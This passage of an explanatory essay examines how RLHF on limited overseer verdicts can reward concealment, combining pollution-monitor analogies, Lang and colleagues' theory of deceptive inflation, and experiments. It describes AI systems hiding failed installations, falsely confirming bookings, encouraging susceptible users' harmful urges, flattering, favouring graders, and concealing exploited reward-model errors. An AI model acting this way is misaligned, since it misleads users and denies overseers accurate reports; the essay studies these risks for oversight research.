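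It is less clear who was responsible. Factories might cut production on monitored days, and counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity, were more likely to have large gaps. But cities were also 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, so some of the gap could come from officials rather than factories. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) studies a cruder tactic, strategically shutting down the monitor.

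Evidence from after monitors closed suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days, not shifting pollution to the other five. Pollution on unmonitored days was at its usual level, so the official record made the air look cleaner than it was.

### Bad news on Fridays

Companies can choose when to announce their earnings, and on Fridays investors may be distracted by the weekend. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared 8,166 Friday announcements with 135,417 on other weekdays between 1995 and mid-2006. They measured how much more the share price rose after very good surprises than after very bad ones. On Fridays the immediate response was 15% smaller, and the delayed response over the following weeks was 70% larger. Trading volume was also 8% lower.

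If investors react less on Fridays, managers who care about the short-term share price have an incentive to release bad news then. An earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2005), found that a Friday announcement was 45% more likely to fall short of expectations.

The main alternative explanation is that companies that announce on Fridays differ from those that announce on other days. They are about 10% smaller on average, and investors might respond slowly to such companies on any day. DellaVigna and Pollet adjusted for size and other differences but acknowledged that they couldn't account for all of them. Roni Michaely and coauthors later compared companies' Friday evening announcements with the same companies' announcements on other evenings and found no difference in how investors responded, according to a seminar abstract published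 by the Tinbergen Institute.

This challenge is serious because comparing a company with itself is the right test. It shows that managers would gain little by releasing bad news on Fridays to hide it, though they may still try. The pollution study is much stronger evidence because a regulator set its schedule, not the people who might exploit it.

### When a gap is worth exploiting

The pollution results suggest that counties exploit a monitoring gap only when it is predictable, easy to exploit, and beneficial to exploit. Counties can read the monitoring calendar, a factory with spare capacity can slow down for a day, and a county near the limit avoids penalties by looking clean. The difference in pollution between days nearly disappears where monitors run daily, because there is no gap to predict, and in counties well below the limit, because they gain nothing by hiding their pollution.

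An AI system in training meets the last condition whenever its reward depends on the overseer's verdict. If omitting a flaw from the description makes approval more likely, the omission earns more reward, even if the model has no representation of the engineer.

Exploiting a gap in presentation is also usually easy, since it can take as little as leaving out a sentence or adding a heading. A model's outputs vary in these ways all the time, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. Trial and error is much less likely to produce an elaborate deception, because a false account that stays consistent across a dozen files rarely comes up by chance, and a half-finished version would probably be penalized.

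How well a model can predict whether concealment will work depends on the kind of gap in oversight. Concealment always works in a permanent blind spot, so the model doesn't need to predict checks. If the overseer checks only some cases, the model needs a visible cue to predict which ones. Random checks provide no such cue, so concealment loses on average if the checks are frequent enough, as in the earlier inspection game. But suppose the engineer checks all the changes that handle payments and no others, and a quarter of flawed changes handle payments. With the same payoffs as in that game, a model that conceals flaws in all other changes gains an average of 0.75 per flaw.

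Trial and error can therefore meet all three conditions for simple kinds of concealment, but it can't exploit a gap that never affected the model's reward. A county official can read next year's monitoring calendar and plan around it before the first monitored day. A model can plan ahead like this only if it represents its overseer in some way, as the copies of o3 described earlier seem to.

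## How training passes an overseer's blind spots to a model

Trial and error teaches a model to conceal flaws only if concealment earns reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when ordinary RLHF rewards concealment. They assume that the AI system sees everything that happens while it works, but the overseer sees only part of it and has to guess the rest.

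### Maximizing how the work looks

Let $s$ be everything that happens in one run of an agent, and let $G(s)$ be the run's return, its total reward according to the overseer's own values. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing actions, and its true value, $J(\pi)$, is the average return over the runs it produces.

The overseer judges a run in four steps.

1. They see an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file.
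2. They form a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, which gives a probability to each run $s'$ that might have produced that log.
3. They average the returns of those possible runs:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

4. They compare two runs, and the higher one run's $G_{\text{obs}}$ is relative to the other's, the more likely they are to pick it.

The developer then fits a reward model as though the overseer had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. Reinforcement learning therefore maximizes

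$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big],$$

which is how good the agent's behavior looks, instead of $J(\pi)$. The reward model can predict the overseer's verdicts perfectly and still lead to this result. Lang and colleagues note that training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

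An overseer can think a run was better than it was or worse than it was. The overestimation and underestimation errors measure the two mistakes:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over a policy's runs.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with some reference policy, if it looks better (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$) and the overseer overestimates it more (a higher $\bar{E}^+$). "Deceptive" here means only that the policy systematically produces false beliefs and scores well as a result, and doesn't imply intent.

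In overjustification, the overseer underestimates the agent less (a lower $\bar{E}^-$), but the work is worse (a lower $J$). Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student meeting an advisor for an hour a week. Going through last week's work would take 15 minutes, but the student spends the full hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same run always produces the same log. If a policy $\pi^*$ is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$, and a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with $\pi^*$.

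The proof is short. For any run, $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ equals $E^+ - E^-$, so averaging over runs gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side rises. This requires $\bar{E}^+$ to rise, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar{E}^-$ to fall, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't establish how large either effect will be, and it compares policies at the endpoint of training, which real training runs may never reach.

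### Installing software

In the first of the paper's two examples, an agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. The attempt works half the time. The drivers alone are worth 1, and the drivers with CUDA are worth 11. A failed attempt lowers the total to −4. If the agent has told the computer to discard error messages, the total falls to −5 instead, because the overseer dislikes concealment.

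If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent either stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. If the overseer considers these equally likely, the expected value is the average, −2.

| Policy | True value ($J$) | How it looks ($J_{\text{obs}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and discard any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

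RLHF selects the third policy, an example of deceptive inflation, because a hidden failure looks like −2 to the overseer and a visible one looks like −4. RLHF stops favoring this policy only when the overseer is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a failure. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example with different levels of suspicion and different penalties for hiding errors, the learned policy switched exactly where their formula predicted.

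An overseer's suspicion can also do harm. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But an overseer who is 90% sure that the agent is hiding a failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA values that log at −4.4, and values attempting the installation and logging the result at −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

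The second example is about a log that is too long. The agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The attempt again succeeds half the time. If having Python alone is worth 0, success is worth 5 and failure −1. By default, the log records only errors, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can request a detailed log that proves success. Suppose this log lowers the value of a success by 1 because the overseer doesn't want to read it.

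| Policy | True value | How it looks if the overseer gives silence a 10% chance of success | How it looks at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't try NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Try with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Try with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the overseer distrusts silence, training produces an agent that shows a detailed log, which is overjustification. Above 30% trust, it instead produces an agent that never tries to install NumPy, because silence already earns most of the credit. Training doesn't select the best policy, a quiet installation attempt, at any level of trust, because the overseer would see either the same silence as with no attempt or an error.

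The label "overjustification" is broader than it sounds. It technically applies in the trusting overseer's case too, because an agent that never installs NumPy never has a quiet success for the overseer to underestimate, but nobody would describe that agent as trying too hard to reassure.

### Beliefs that lag behind the agent

Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ when the overseer knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about it. In the CUDA example, an overseer who knows that the agent always discards errors will read every silent log as a failure, and the trick's apparent value drops from 4.5 to its true value of 3. In other cases, the overseer may still be wrong about a particular run, but the mistakes cancel out on average. Such an overseer could even judge the policy correctly without any logs, by working out its expected return.

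This is a much weaker safeguard than it seems, because training changes the policy after the overseer has judged it. In the NumPy example, suppose the agent always tries to install NumPy with the default log, and the overseer knows it. Silence then always means success, so the overseer correctly values a silent log at 5. A reward model fitted to those verdicts gives 5 to any silent log, including one from an agent that didn't try. Not trying now appears to be worth 5 and trying quietly only 2, so the agent learns not to try.

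If the overseer finds out and gives new verdicts, silence becomes worth 0, and the detailed log, at 1.5, looks like the best policy. The agent then never produces a silent log, so the overseer sees nothing that would restore their trust, and the agent can get stuck with a worse policy than the one it started with. The overseer's beliefs about the current agent were accurate at the start of each round.

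A reward model scores a new policy using beliefs about the old one, so its scores lag behind the policy. Frequent updates shorten the lag, and in the CUDA example that is enough to stop the trick from being rewarded once the overseer becomes suspicious. In the NumPy example, however, updates can't make quiet installation look best, because no matter what the overseer believes, it looks worse than not trying.

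### When the overseer chooses what to see

Lang and colleagues treat the observation as a fixed feature of the environment, so applying their result to an overseer who could look further but decides not to takes a fairly direct inference. If an engineer always reads the test results and the explanation but never traces how data flows through the code, then what the engineer sees is a fixed function of the code change, and the theorem applies without changes. The attention cost λ helps determine how much that function leaves out.

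When an engineer's reading varies from day to day, the observations are no longer deterministic. The equation behind the theorem's proof still holds on average, but a reward model fitted to the engineer's verdicts may not recover $G_{\text{obs}}$.

When an overseer skips a check, what training rewards depends partly on what the overseer assumes the check would have found. In the CUDA example, raising the overseer's suspicion from 50% to 90% removes the reward for hiding errors, even though the overseer sees nothing new. In the NumPy example, no assumption fixes the problem, so someone has to change what the overseer sees, perhaps by adding one line to the log after a successful installation.

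Rational inattention can also make the lag worse, because an engineer who thinks hidden failures are too rare to be worth looking for won't notice when training makes them common.

### What the reward model adds

Developers usually fit one reward model to many people's judgments. Suppose half the raters are 95% sure that a silent log hides a failed CUDA installation, and the other half are 50% sure. They all compare this log, which does hide a failure, with one that shows the failure. Under the logistic formula for comparisons, the suspicious raters pick the silent log 33% of the time and the others pick it 88% of the time. Overall, raters pick the silent log in 61% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.43 higher. Training therefore rewards hiding errors, even though half the raters usually prefer the log that shows the failure.

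The reward model also scores outputs that no rater has compared. Raters might see thousands of routine installations in which an empty log meant that nothing had gone wrong. A reward model that learned to score empty logs highly could do the same for a risky database update, where those raters would have opened the full record. People can check more carefully when the stakes rise, but a reward model's scores reflect that caution only if it learned it from enough high-stakes cases.

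Some errors in the verdicts matter much less than others. Suppose raters prefer the clearer of two explanations 75% of the time but record the wrong choice in a random 20% of cases. The clearer explanation then wins 65% of comparisons, and the reward for clarity falls from about 1.1 to 0.6. The reward still favors clarity, but training may be slower, and the developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to detect the preference with the same confidence.

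Systematic errors in raters' judgments push the model in the wrong direction. If raters pick the more confident of two equally accurate explanations 60% of the time, the reward model gives confidence a bonus of about 0.4. The 60% figure can be estimated to within about ten percentage points from 100 comparisons and to within about one from 10,000, so more data makes the reward model match the raters' bias more closely.

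Random errors can still steer training if they affect some aspects more than others. If raters make many more random errors when judging security than when judging clarity, the average reward for security shrinks, just as it does when the engineer rarely checks it. When the two conflict, the model will favor clarity, even though no rater is biased against security.

### Why some traits spread

The theorem describes where training ends up, but not how quickly a habit such as discarding errors becomes common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is designed to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Most arguments about how training changes traits are still qualitative,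 and the team hopes that measurements will give researchers a common way to compare and test them.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies similar questions with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under natural selection. The simplest version assumes that each training step raises an output's probability in proportion to how far its reward $R$ is above average. If $T$ measures the trait and η is the size of the step, then

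$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, T).$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with the trait tend to earn more reward than outputs without it. In the CUDA example, discarding errors looks 1 point better than logging them. If a share $f$ of runs discard errors and the rest log them, the covariance is $f(1-f)$. Discarding errors therefore spreads about 25 times as fast when half the runs do it as when 1% do. If no run does it, it can't spread, however much reward it would earn.

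A trait can also spread without affecting the overseer's verdict. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* describes a simulation, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, that rewarded an action's quality and ignored a second trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones.

Training can change aspects of a model's output that are in an overseer's blind spot. Suppose half of a coding agent's changes come with a clear explanation, and the code is insecure in 60% of those changes and 40% of the others. If the overseer rewards only clarity, and training simply makes the clear changes more common, the share of insecure code rises from 50% to 60%. It stops rising once every explanation is clear, because insecure code then no longer earns more reward on average. A real model might generalize differently, since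 making one kind of output more likely also affects others.

Working out what the overseer will see could raise a model's reward in almost any task, while discarding errors helps only when there are errors to discard. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about how to get reward. In the toy model, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. If this holds for large models, training on more kinds of tasks could turn many separate tricks into one general habit of looking good to the overseer.

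### Correcting for what the overseer believes

If a developer knew what the overseer believed on seeing each log, they could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. For example, the developer could infer that an overseer liked a silent log because they assumed NumPy was installed, not because they liked silence. Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated overseers in four versions of their installation examples. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The corrected version found the best policy in three, including both versions of the NumPy example, where the resulting policy installed quietly at both 10% and 90% trust.

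In the fourth version, the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, the agent still learned to discard errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the overseer's verdicts depend only on the average return of the two cases. The true return is 11 for both, but if the overseer considers them equally likely, returns of 100 with errors discarded and −78 with errors logged would produce the same verdicts. Even a developer who knew the overseer's beliefs perfectly couldn't tell which returns were right.

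Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Treating the beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, they prove that the verdicts are consistent with any return function of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change that averages to zero under the overseer's belief about every possible log. $G'$ must also be something that rewards for individual states could add up to. If the only such change is zero, the verdicts determine the true returns up to a constant, as they do in the NumPy example. Otherwise, more comparisons of the same kind can't settle the matter. One of the three successes was lucky in this sense, because the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain.

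Nobody knows an overseer's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling what overseers expect of the features they care about, such as whether a program works.

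In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré propose that a developer without an exact model of human evaluators' beliefs could use a more flexible model that can represent everything the exact one can. They suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model, adapted to mimic human evaluators, might provide it. The proposal is preliminary, and the added flexibility may increase ambiguity, because a model that allows for more possible beliefs and values can leave more of them consistent with the same verdicts.

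Modeling an overseer's beliefs can therefore correct the conclusions a developer draws from the overseer's verdicts, but it can't recover a distinction that never affected those verdicts. To tell apart the two kinds of successful CUDA installation, someone would have to look at the commands the agent ran as well as the log.

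## What experiments with trained models have found

The theory predicts that training on an overseer's verdicts makes a model's work look better, but improves the work itself only where the verdicts depend on its real quality. To test this, researchers have to train a model and compare the quality of its work with what reviewers think of it. Some have trained models in a fairly ordinary way and looked for a gap between the two. Others have planted the incentive, belief or behavior themselves. A gap found after ordinary training suggests that developers could cause one by accident, while planted behavior shows only that a model is capable of it.

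### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for an unplanned gap between what human reviewers approve and what is correct, using two small language models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks had a reliable way to check answers. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

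The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how reviewers check code. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To approximate this limited checking, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a reviewer's verdicts, close to the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between a reviewer's verdicts and the programs' true correctness (0.49).

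After the model was trained, 35 people hired through a freelancing site judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

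| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, and the researchers compared it only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first setting, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

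Reviewers put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the other version's. They used the full three minutes on answers from both, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. In the earlier models of attention, an overseer misses more defects by looking less, but these reviewers missed more despite similar effort because training had changed what a short check could reveal.

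After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed. Programs written by the trained coding model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied on tests instead of reading the code. These programs also contained fewer of the edge-case errors that reviewers look for first. One of them passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program.

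Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled reviewers much less often. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the effect, which seems to come from the imperfect reward. The effect looks like deceptive inflation, in which an overseer gives a model's work more credit because they overestimate it.

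### A reward model that never saw the story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique in ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of the conference that published the original paper. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but had almost no information for checking its accuracy.

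The model in training had a similar handicap, because the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it rated 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. If a model can't find the right answer and its judge couldn't recognize it, the model can earn more reward only by making its argument more convincing. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

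They then corrected one of the three settings, the one with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model give its argument before its answer. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70% instead.)

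Because this rerun changed several things at once, the critics also tried the new setup with the shortened stories and the blind reward model put back. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text clearly mattered a great deal. But the critics define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that didn't happen. Missing text therefore can't be the only cause of the reward hacking they had reproduced with the original code, although they say in their summary that it is. Their definition is also stricter than the original claim that approval rose while correctness hardly changed. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance would still fit that claim.

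Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were part of the design, since real supervision often involves limited information, and that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other evidence, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the limits. The second point is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists what the reward models received, and the story isn't on the list. But the appendix also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could easily assume the story was left out of both lists for brevity.

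The critique reran only one of the three settings and used no human raters, so it doesn't show how people would judge the corrected model. Its case against the programming result is weaker. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. However, training on true correctness made the programs more accurate and the reviewers' confidence better calibrated. That run probably had the same limits, and if so, they can't be the whole explanation.

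The question-answering result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is useful evidence about overseers who see very little. A reward model that sees only the argument will train a model to argue persuasively. If the reward model can also see the story, and the model in training has enough text to find the answer, answering correctly can become a better way to earn reward. However, the arguments misled the original reviewers even though they had the story. So a model that learns to persuade an overseer who sees very little may also persuade one who has the story but only three minutes to check it.

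The programming setting is closer to ordinary inattention because its reward measured something real but checked too little of it. It remains the better evidence that a hurried overseer's habits can shape the mistakes a model makes.

### Flattery, length and formatting

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. This was unplanned and not part of an experiment. The update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the problem may have come from combining them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

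Users exposed the problem much faster than the tests had. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, before rolling the update back.

This is strong evidence that a flattering model can pass a developer's checks, but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. The episode fits the theory well, but OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a version of the update trained without the reward for thumbs-up ratings. The company also suspects that memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, and a single product release isn't enough to separate these explanations.

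Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences will make a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The ideal solution to the usual RLHF objective multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

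Training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when that agreement has a positive covariance with $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's outputs, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes for it. When $\beta$ is small, this means that answers agreeing with the user's false belief earn more reward on average than answers correcting it.

A modest bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with a user's mistake 60% of the time. Agreement then gets a reward bonus of ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 raised to the power β.

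| How often the original model agrees | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% |

With strong training, the model agrees with a user's mistake more often than the raters preferred. The effect is much smaller for a model that rarely agreed before training, and Shapira and colleagues note that it nearly vanishes when the original model is confident enough in its own knowledge that the user's opinion doesn't change its answer.

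The table assumes that every agreeing answer gets the same bonus. If rewards vary, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate the model's output once training optimizes strongly enough for reward, even if agreement earns less on average. A developer who compares only average scores could therefore conclude that a reward model discourages flattery and still end up with a more flattering model.

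Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement higher on a fair number of benchmark prompts, and that these differences in score changed the trained models' behavior in every configuration they tried. Earlier studies had also found more flattery after training with reward models, but most were observational and couldn't establish whether the reward or the training algorithm was responsible.

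Wen and colleagues cite an older example, a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and coauthors trained a model against a reward model built from votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The model's answers became long and their quality fell, though nobody had set out to reward length.

Heavy formatting could spread in the same way, because many AI judges prefer markdown to the same content in plain text. But a judge's preference doesn't show how much a model has learned from it. To measure that, researchers would need to compare a model's formatting before and after training with such a judge, and ideally train a second copy with a judge that ignores layout.

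### Different behavior for different users

Carroll, one of the three critics, doesn't dispute that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They designed situations where a harmful answer could earn a better rating, but didn't show the model what such an answer would look like.

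In one situation, a user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often told users the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. This closely resembles the earlier example of an agent that hides a failed installation, except that here a language model learned the behavior in training.

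In another situation, users told a chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. In one version, only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

The model could do this because each conversation came with background about the user. In the main version, this background implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even without that implication, as long as something distinguished the two groups. Users' ratings are riskier than paid raters' in this respect, because a model usually has no such information about a paid rater and can learn only what works on raters in general.

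Behavior that depends on the user is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests of flattery and toxicity didn't help much either. Training often left scores unchanged even when every user was susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

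Williams and colleagues then added a second overseer, the language model GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking, a tactic the second overseer was much worse at recognizing. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

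The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, so it can't show how often real ratings reward this kind of behavior. But it does show that a fairly simple training method can produce such behavior in a safety-trained model within a few rounds. The researchers saw similar increases in harmful behavior with several versions of Google's Gemma 2.

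### What a model believes about its grader

In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents to give copies of the model different beliefs about their grader. The trend toward siding with the grader was unplanned.

A later version of the model might just learn better from documents, so the researchers also tested beliefs unrelated to honesty. Some documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones, and others reversed the preferences. The researchers did the same for two other coding style choices, and they set four authorities against one another: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law.

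Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average influence rose as training went on. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership. Those results should have changed too if later versions were just better at learning from documents. The rise in the grader's influence was clearest on short Python problems and on the task that involved breaking a promise. It was smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and moral dilemmas.

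The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before learning anything from the documents. It behaved honestly mainly when it had learned instead that the grader rewards honesty. The results were similar on a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The researchers also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by deliberately rewarding them for cheating on programming tests. On one point of coding style, the grader's average influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat on them.

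The trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Models also often recognize tests, and some of the models that Højmark and colleagues examined sided with users because they guessed that the test rewarded this.

### A model built to exploit its reward model

A model that has learned about a blind spot might exploit it even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. Anthropic deliberately built such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They trained a model on documents describing these errors, including news articles and research abstracts, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited errors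 among the other five.

The model then exploited the other five, which it had only read about. It also exploited new errors described in its prompt. In one example, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of computer code. When asked about another of the articles, which was about solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block.

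At first the model sometimes admitted what it was doing when asked. The researchers then trained it to hide this as well, partly by rewarding it for not acknowledging flaws in its training. Four teams later tried to discover what was wrong with the model. The three with access to its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3. Their model also exploited errors that its later training had never rewarded, and its admissions fell almost to zero after concealment training. It generalized better when they trained it on pairs of high- and low-reward answers than when they trained it to imitate only high-reward answers. This suggests that comparisons, the usual data for RLHF, may be especially effective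 for teaching a model what its judge rewards.

These experiments show that what a model has read about an overseer can affect how the model behaves. They don't show how often this happens when researchers don't supply that information. Real training data contains no list of a reward model's errors, although published research on the biases of AI judges could have a similar effect.

A safeguard that catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave may miss one that learned to mislead its reviewers without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

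### The missing experiment

None of these studies does all three of the following: measure how overseers spend their attention, train a model on their verdicts, and track how the model's work changes. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest. They counted the tests that reviewers wrote, built a reward to match, and later recorded how long people spent on the trained model's programs. But the reward only imitated the reviewers. All the reviewers also had the same ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether more attention would have produced a better model.

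Existing preference data rarely includes raters' working conditions, so it can't easily fill the gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead propose ways to look for traces of raters' states in finished models, but without a record of those conditions, the cause of even a clear trace would be uncertain.

To test the effect of limited attention directly, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to spend either two or ten minutes on each code change, and record which files they open and which tests they run. They would then train one copy of a model on each group's verdicts and have experts without a time limit score both copies' work for security, correctness and clarity. If limited attention is the cause, the copy trained on the hurried reviewers' verdicts should do worse mainly on the aspects those reviewers skipped. If both copies neglect security equally, even though only one group checked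 it, something else must be causing the neglect.

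## How limited attention can be better spent

Overseers can use their attention better without waiting for that experiment. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that overseeing AI agents means allocating attention, whereas overseeing older software mostly meant giving commands. An overseer can change what they check, how predictable the checks are, how much effort each takes, or how much work needs checking. Any of these changes can also affect what training rewards.

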